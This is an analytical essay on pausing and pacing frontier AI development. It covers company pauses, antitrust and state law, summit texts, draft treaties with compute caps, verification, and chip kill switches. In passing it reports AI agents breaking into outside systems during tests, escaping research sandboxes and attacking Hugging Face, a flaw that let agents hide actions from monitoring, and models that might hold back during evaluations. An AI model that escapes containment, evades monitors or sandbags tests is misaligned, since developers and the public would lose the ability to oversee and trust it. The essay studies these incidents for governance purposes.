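| Pause | Did an earlier rule require it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, July | OpenAI cited none; critics thought the Critical clause applied | OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately |
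| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks | OpenAI cited none | OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: work on Astra without the new controls, from 7 August | Yes, at least in part | OpenAI moved the work to more secure systems |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Not clearly; OpenAI set new requirements during the pause | OpenAI had put the new requirements in place |
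| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, 11 days in September | OpenAI cited none | OpenAI attacked its own systems and fixed the flaws |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models, several weeks | Anthropic cited none | Anthropic added safeguards |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning, several weeks | Anthropic cited none | Most of it resumed; some awaited manual review or better monitoring |

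The entries on OpenAI's summer pauses draw on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's pauses followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. OODAloop summarises what stayed on hold afterwards.

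OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training on 1 October. The public learned of this on 23 October, so for three weeks a competitor relying on public statements could have believed that training was still paused. The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

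Discretion worked better here than its critics might have predicted. Managers stopped work in situations that no written trigger covered, and OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. This fits the simple model in which discretion performs better relative to a rigid rule as surprises get larger. Nobody had written a threshold for agents that attack another company during a test, and Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

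But both companies had strong reasons of their own to stop. Agents that could escape onto the internet could also damage the developer's systems and expose it to lawsuits. The managers who decided to stop also decided when to start again. The pauses were short and overlapped, so neither company held back for long while the other kept training. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a developer would do so for a year.

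A better trigger might be an incident instead of a capability. Developers could promise to stop certain training whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and to resume only when outside evaluators have confirmed that the problem is fixed. The victim of a break-in can often detect it, whereas outsiders can't see the score on a private test. However, the rule would apply only after something had gone wrong, and it would give developers a reason to hide incidents that victims missed.

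### A proposal to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In it he called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day. Holland & Knight divides the proposal into three steps.

The first step would place independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common limits. A model that showed a given capability would have to pass set safety checks before further development, and the limits might also cover training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally,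 governments would extend the arrangement to undemocratic countries, with inspections.

Embedded evaluators address the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can keep a promise to pace themselves only if they learn of a breach soon enough. A pilot earlier in the year provides some evidence of what such evaluators can find. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

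Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's consent may hesitate to publish something that would end that access. The evaluators would also need permission to tell competitors about a breach, or at least to confirm that none had happened.

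US antitrust law is an obstacle to AI developers agreeing on common limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could view an agreement between developers to train smaller models or release them more slowly as a restriction of output.

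A safety purpose may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the defence rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable.

Holland & Knight suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Separate timetables, however, would remove each developer's assurance that the others will slow down too, which is the part of the agreement that matters most for restraint. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support", for example through mediation or waivers. A statute that set the same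 limit for everyone would mostly avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its competitors.

American antitrust law may also favour the form Anthropic chose in February. The Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a company runs less legal risk by announcing on its own what it will do if others are careful than by negotiating the same terms with them. Regulators can still treat some public announcements as invitations to collude.

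### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence that was milder than a pacing agreement. According to the Associated Press, it covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord sets out what companies "should" do. Negotiators usually write "shall" for a duty and "should" for advice, so the wording makes it hard to accuse a signatory of breaking a promise. The White House commitments of 2023 were also voluntary, but in them the companies "commit" to each item. The outside auditor could still matter if its findings became public, because other companies and legislators could then see who had ignored the advice.

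### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A company that makes a public promise may be legally bound by it even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Commission has long applied this prohibition to privacy policies. To win a case, the Commission must show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their choices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order, which had resulted from broken privacy promises.

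Safety policies are a harder case because few people choose a chatbot by reading its developer's promises about biological weapons, so the Commission might struggle to show that a broken promise mattered to consumers. Business customers who bought a model partly because of its developer's safety record might be a better example. State laws can also let others sue. Under the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, for instance, people who suffer actual damage from a deceptive practice can sue without waiting for an official to act.

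California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

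These laws make a voluntary promise legally binding without specifying its contents. A company could comply by promising to take whatever measures it considers appropriate, much like a state under the discretionary cap. It may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so California's law helps make companies comply with their current promises but does little to make those promises last.

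The penalties are modest as well. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that California's law covers. The law probably works mainly by exposing a company to investigation and bad publicity, and by giving its own lawyers a reason to object. In February the Midas Project turned a dispute over the wording of a voluntary policy into a legal accusation. It argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the California law because the company had not followed its own framework.

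Developers have responded by putting their legal compliance commitments and their broader safety commitments in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to match the requirements of California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents are practical because the laws define risks differently, but they also let a company put modest promises in the document that a state can enforce and more ambitious ones elsewhere. Chiba and colleagues found a similar pattern among democracies, which seem to promise less when they expect to be held to their promises. Consumer-protection law might still apply to the more ambitious document.

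Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach, and the people best placed to notice usually work for the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, because many of the risks came from conduct that was not yet illegal. California's law now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns.

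In a newsletter on its policy work, OpenAI called for California's law to go further and require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, as OpenAI itself had begun to do more widely after the July attack. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A developer that already pays for monitoring has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for it too, and a state can require it of all of them without an agreement among developers that the Sherman Act might forbid.

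## AI agreements between governments, signed and proposed

A law can slow every developer in one country but not their rivals abroad, so governments find it as hard as companies do to slow down alone. By the autumn of 2026, governments had signed several AI agreements, but none limited how large or capable a model could become. Treaties that would set such limits exist only as researchers' drafts.

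### What governments have signed

The best-known texts come from a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on the risks. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU, without China, aimed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. Over the series, the number of signatories grew but the commitments did not become firmer, although the later hosts also invited more countries.

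The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. A year after it opened for signature, it still did not have the five ratifications it needed.

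Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. A large training run would therefore usually fall outside it. The clause closest to a limit requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. This duty to consider a restriction is binding, but it leaves as much to each government's judgement as the discretionary cap does.

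In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is unconditional and fairly clear, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it, and there is little sign that either wanted to hand that decision to a machine. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

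| Text | Legal force | Conditionality | Duration | Who judges what is owed | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Not binding | None | Open-ended | Each government | Free |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | National security exempt | Unlimited | Each party, which reports to the others | About three months' notice |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Binding | Compute threshold | Unlimited, open to amendment | European Commission and EU courts | Only by leaving the EU |
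| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Not binding | None | Open-ended | Each government | Free |
| US–China AI dialogue | Not binding | The channel is for incidents | Open-ended | Each government | Free |

The incident channel may still be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, the American government could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. That could matter a good deal in an assurance game, but the channel does not commit either government to restrain its developers.

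### How the EU postponed its own law

The EU AI Act is legislation, not a treaty, but it binds 27 states, and none can repeal it alone. It includes a contingent commitment with a numerical trigger. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

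Other parts of the Act cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from August 2028.

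The Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which took the decision about timing away from the Commission and gave companies a date to plan for.

The postponement resembles Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, because both promises changed shortly before they would have become burdensome. Another explanation is that the technical standards were unfinished, so companies would have had to meet duties that nobody had yet explained in detail. The amendment also left the duties on the largest models in place. Even so, a legally binding rule was changed before it took effect, only two years after governments adopted it.

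Legal force did affect who had to agree to the change. Anthropic could rewrite its policy on its own, while the EU needed a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of member states. A permanent cap between two states would similarly protect each against the other's change of mind, but the two governments could postpone or drop it together if developers in both countries lobbied hard enough.

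### A halt supervised by two rivals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the strictest draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods because it expects that doing so would cause human extinction.

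Their treaty divides training runs into three bands. It prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art by August 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The treaty does not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because many models trained above the main limit are already public and nobody can recall them.

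The top band is a rule, but the middle band depends on judgement, because either inspector may refuse a run and the draft does not list acceptable grounds. Unlike the discretionary cap, the middle band gives discretion to the rival as well as to the state that made the promise. This makes the commitment stricter, though an inspector could abuse that discretion to delay a competitor's harmless product.

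Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be impractical.

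That safety margin holds only if algorithms don't improve. In recent years, the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years after the treaty was signed, the 16 chips could do in 81 days what would have taken them two years at signing. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that capabilities would otherwise keep rising under any compute limit.

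The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore block a lasting change and keep the old threshold in force while better algorithms made it less strict. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then after a little over four years a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit what would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

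The vetoes are a bigger problem when a state suspects cheating. The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, and a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

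A finding that either of the two has broken the treaty would need the same consensus. If they disagree, the remaining remedy is the draft's "protective actions". As a last resort, a party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other parties would promise not to treat this as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory. The draft thus has strong enforcement against small states, but it provides few options between complaint and force in a dispute between the two largest.

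The treaty would also be difficult to leave. It has no end date, and a party that cites "extraordinary events" may withdraw on twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it would remain subject to protective actions if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which sanctions failed to stop its weapons programme. A government might object that a right to withdraw means little if it must first give up the clusters and equipment it wanted to keep.

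### A pause that safety institutes decide

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which developers that exceed a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management instead of a ban. If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

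The proposed treaty leaves the compute threshold to the institutes. Thresholds in other proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, so a model just above the threshold could be anything from a small research model to one that was at the frontier a few years ago. The condition for a pause, unacceptable risk, is a standard rather than a rule because the treaty does not define it.

The proposal is ambiguous about the burden of proof. One provision requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while another requires a pause if they determine that it does. The two lead to the same decision when test results are conclusive. But Anthropic's results were often inconclusive, in which case the first provision would stop development and the second would let it continue. Negotiators would probably spend more time on this difference than on the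 threshold.

Governments would also have to settle whose institute decides. Testers need security clearance to examine a model's inner workings, so an institute may be able to run such tests only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its findings. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of institutes, but each government would in effect be judging its own companies. They also note that researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work, but none is an official national institute.

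The proposal has no term, no withdrawal clause and no penalty for a state that fails to order a pause. If governments signed it as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default rules would make it hard for a party to leave. A party might not need to leave, though, because it could have its own institute conclude that the risk was acceptable.

### A framework to fill in later

The framework convention that Villalobos and Maas examine would leave most of these choices to later protocols on subjects such as safety or sharing the benefits of AI. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the intended protocols in the first treaty, with a timetable for each, and setting up verification and an international institution from the start. They also recommend offering members economic benefits, such as market access.

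A related proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues lists nine possible protocols. It would let only an international laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would prohibit anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. The prohibition would have no practical effect until governments agreed how to measure those levels.

| | Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Framework convention |
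|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; limits on research | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | General duties first, specific ones in protocols |
| Trigger | None for the ban | Compute threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Left to protocols |
| Judge | American and Chinese inspectors; a council on which both have vetoes | AI safety institutes | A new institution, with powers to be agreed |
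| Term | Unlimited, reviewed every three years | Not stated | Left to negotiators |
| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors on site, intelligence, interviews | Supply-chain records, remote monitoring, inspections | Basic mechanisms specified at the start |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice, after disabling large clusters | Not stated | Left to negotiators |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Left to states | Left to negotiators |

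The framework convention is the easiest of the three to join, but its first stage restrains almost no one. Moving from a framework to binding limits took two years for the ozone treaties and five for the climate treaties. Several generations of AI models could appear in either period. Villalobos and Maas's timetable would help only if the parties kept to it, and governments missed the Paris deadline for proposing risk thresholds.

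### How a limit should end

Finke borrows the two-stage design but has the states accept the restriction at once and decide later how it will end. This would avoid an unrestricted first stage and let the states learn how safety research progresses under a limit before they write the conditions for relaxing it.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. An *accurate* condition is met when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. A *verifiable* one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition should also *preserve sovereignty*, so that a state whose view of AI changes has an alternative to breaking the agreement, and *precedent* in earlier treaties helps. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

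The table gives Finke's ratings. The last column, which is not Finke's, combines them into a rough score, with high counted as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the criteria weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order.

| The limit relaxes or ends when... | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness has progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
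| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| Never, unless all parties agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
| A fixed term expires | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| A condition agreed later comes true | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium | – |

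"Preparedness" means safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It scores best, but nobody knows how to measure it. Finke describes one defence against misuse that experts attacked for about 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that required a model to withstand 3,000 hours of testing would have relaxed the limit based on the first result.

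The score for a lack of incidents is probably too generous. Under a cap, developers would not be building the most dangerous models, so a few years without incidents would be little evidence of what would happen without the cap. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident. The weakness of a global AI project is that if the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out.

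Finke recommends that the limit last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. These conditions would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit for another two or let it end. A party could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

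The arrangement's main weakness is that a state wanting to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free after five years without breaking any promise. Negotiators could instead make the cap continue by default until both states accepted a way to end it. The more cautious state could then block every condition, and the other would have more reason to withdraw. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions, but if only two states sign, that subset would be a single state.

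Five years may also be the wrong length. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. But in Gan's model of a pause, cheating becomes harder to deter long before five years have passed. A five-year cap would need inspections that become stricter each year, which Finke's proposal does not include.

### When an outsider catches up

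Suppose the two states have adopted the five-year cap with Finke's withdrawal clause. In the third year, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to exceed C and starts building a data centre. If construction takes four months, as in the fastest case so far, and training takes three, that country will have a model above the cap seven months after construction starts.

The two members have more chips and could complete an equally large run in one month, but they must first wait out their notice period. If they discover the project in month *d* and immediately give four months' notice, they will finish in month *d* + 5. To have their own model no later than the outsider, they need to discover the project by month 2. With twelve months' notice, they would have to give notice six months before construction began. Finke also cites a planned construction time of 12 months for the largest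 data centres. The outsider would then finish in month 15, and members would have to discover the project by month 10 under the shorter notice period or month 2 under the longer one.

A four-month notice period therefore works if intelligence services are quick, but it solves the problem by ending the cap, and the two states that had been holding back would then join the outsider in a three-way race. A state that wanted to escape the cap could also exaggerate the outsider's activity, since each party decides for itself whether an event is extraordinary.

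An escalator clause, like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, would do less damage. If both states confirmed that an outsider had trained a model larger than C, the cap would rise only to that size. Both states could then match the outsider while remaining bound to each other by the cap. But they would have to agree on what the outsider had done, and each might be reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind its estimate.

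The other three caps work less well here. A state bound by the permanent cap would need its partner's consent to respond. The triggered cap depends on tests of models in the two member states, so a dangerous model elsewhere would not activate it. Once it was in force, an outsider's progress would not relax it. Under the discretionary cap, each state could decide, without telling the other, that larger runs had become safe enough.

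Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop the outsider. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would last perhaps a couple of years without wider enforcement. Members would therefore deny chips to countries that stayed out and offer those that joined access to supervised computing. MIRI argues in a separate post that this is feasible because so few companies control the chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out.

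MIRI acknowledges that denying chips to a country outside the agreement does less to stop it from gaining skilled people and better algorithms. A few experts who moved there could help it considerably, and research there could reduce the number of chips it needed. MIRI expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome its disadvantage this way.

The two notice periods follow from different fears. The governments Finke describes worry about being overtaken, so they need to be able to leave within months. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it, so joining the race would be no defence and a quick exit would only weaken the agreement. Two governments that disagreed about this could sign the same cap and not find out until someone outside the agreement joined the race.

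### What inspectors would have to check

The permanent and five-year caps require the same basic evidence of where the chips are and what they are doing. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most practical source, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally controls built into the chips. Chip makers could report their buyers, and cloud companies each customer's computing use. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are less certain to find one with 1,000, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

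Finding the chips doesn't reveal whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors can probably distinguish the two if they have continuous access to the site. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. A cap also needs a rule for when to count several runs as one, or developers could stay under it by splitting a large run into small ones.

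Under the five-year cap, inspectors would also have to watch for preparations for a surge when the cap expires. They could count new data centres and chips, but these might also serve customers of existing models. Hiring and research plans would be even harder to interpret.

The triggered cap needs a test that both states trust. Inspectors would need deep access to the models to confirm that each developer had submitted its most capable one, and that neither the developer nor the model had held back during the test. Governments and companies guard such access more closely than the locations of data centres. The states would also have to start monitoring chips before the trigger was met, because Scher and colleagues allow 120 days just to register and consolidate clusters. If monitoring began only after a dangerous test result, the states would have no reliable check on each other for at least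 four months.

Inspectors could hardly prove a violation of the discretionary cap, but regular reports on large training runs would let each state see how the other was using its discretion. A government that noticed its rival's runs growing could ask for an explanation before deciding to expand its own.

People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them. The draft also offers asylum to anyone who reveals a secret project, which would matter most in countries where a whistleblower could expect to go to prison.

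### Promises built into the chips

In the agreements described so far, states have to detect a breach and then decide how to respond. Hardware could make the response almost automatic. Scher and colleagues mention three possibilities: switches that let each state permanently shut down the other's large clusters, chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Finke mentions a similar scheme in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure.

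The original prisoner's dilemma shows why this could help. A state gets 3 if both hold back and 5 if it races alone. Suppose its partner discovers a secret run in time with probability *p* and shuts down the chips, leaving the cheater with 0. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *p*), which is no more than 3 if *p* is at least 0.4. The agreement then holds even if the states are impatient or never deal with each other again.

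A threat to shut down a cheater's chips is also more credible than a threat to race. In Gan's model, a state that fears a race enough may prefer to let the cheater win. Shutting down the chips is less risky for the state that does it, and it stops the dangerous training run instead of starting a second one.

But the same switch could tempt a state to shut down its rival's chips even if the rival had not breached the agreement, then race alone with little fear of being overtaken. Each side would need to be sure that it could still shut down the other's chips after losing its own. Licences that expire unless both sides renew them are somewhat safer, because if one state refuses to renew, the other can refuse too. Even so, a government whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on AI would be reluctant to give a rival this power over them.

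The technology isn't ready either. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote controls. Scher and colleagues expect reliable mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, plus time to install. An agreement signed before then would have to use on-site inspectors or keep the chips switched off.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A promise might also become harder to break if the AI agents that a government relies on refused to help. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states agree to require certain agents to treat a treaty's text as a limit on what they do for their users. If an official asked such an agent to schedule a training run larger than C, it would check the request against the treaty and refuse. A government planning a breach would then have to manage without those agents, which would get harder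 as AI did more of the work of training models.

This works best for rule-bound commitments. An agent can check a planned run against a numerical limit, but under the discretionary cap it would have almost no grounds to refuse one, because its own government decides what is necessary. A treaty for AI agents to follow would also need an agreed way to interpret unclear terms, or each state would train its agents on the interpretation that suited it.

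The main difficulty is that the state making the promise controls the agents. It could retrain them or secretly use others, so its partner would have to verify which models were running and how they had been trained. That could be as hard as verifying the cap itself.

Treaty-following agents also don't yet refuse forbidden requests reliably enough to replace inspectors. If an agent refused 91.5% of them, as Astra did in OpenAI's hacking tests, a government that made ten independent attempts with different wording would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Such agents might still slow a breach and leave more evidence of it.

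### Whether to write treaties before governments want them

All these drafts assume that governments will eventually want a limit. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that agreements written before that point, including conditional ones, will fail. His main example is the Washington Naval Treaty. Good arguments against the arms race had existed for years, but the powers signed only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

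In his view, no major AI power currently gains from an agreement that the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own developers without foreign help, and it distrusts anything that China supports. Both countries see their best models as strategic assets, so the inspections that would make a treaty enforceable look like a security risk. Smaller countries have too little leverage to pressure either one.

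Leicht's strongest point is that treaties take years to negotiate, and governments may repeatedly change their minds about what AI is during that time. If talks begin with deepfakes and copyright and end with military power, ministers will discard compromises that lower officials made for other reasons. He points to the EU AI Act, which began as technical regulation and nearly failed once AI became a political issue. The later postponement of the Act's high-risk rules also fits his argument, although other parts took effect on schedule.

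Leicht expects governments to act only in response to events, through narrow deals that leaders make under pressure. He therefore thinks researchers should keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer", so that politicians can adopt one part without accepting the rest. He also thinks they should help officials in countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, to understand AI before a crisis. He doesn't think reactive agreements will necessarily be good. The Treaty of Versailles also came out of rushed talks among leaders who ignored their experts.

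The events of 2026 support part of his prediction. The United States and China announced a narrow incident channel about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The channel goes further than his account of the two governments' incentives would suggest, but it is still far from a limit on training.

Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but they propose starting now with measures that governments might accept, such as hotlines and shared information about large data centres, and building up to the full treaty in stages. They argue that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes secret state projects more likely. If developers train a dangerous model before governments act, a treaty will have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, and use is much harder to verify than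 training.

Scher and colleagues also want a text ready for when leaders become willing, and expect governments to divide it among several agreements. The two positions differ mainly over whether a short proposal adopted in a crisis could be enough. It could be enough for a declaration or a hotline, but a cap also needs chip registers, trained inspectors and probably new hardware, which leaders can't produce in a night of negotiations.

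Suppose each year has a 20% chance of a crisis that makes both governments willing to sign, and a workable verification system takes three years to build. If engineers start now, they have a 51% chance of finishing before the first such crisis. If they wait for the crisis, the governments will have to choose between a cap that neither can check and three more years without a cap.
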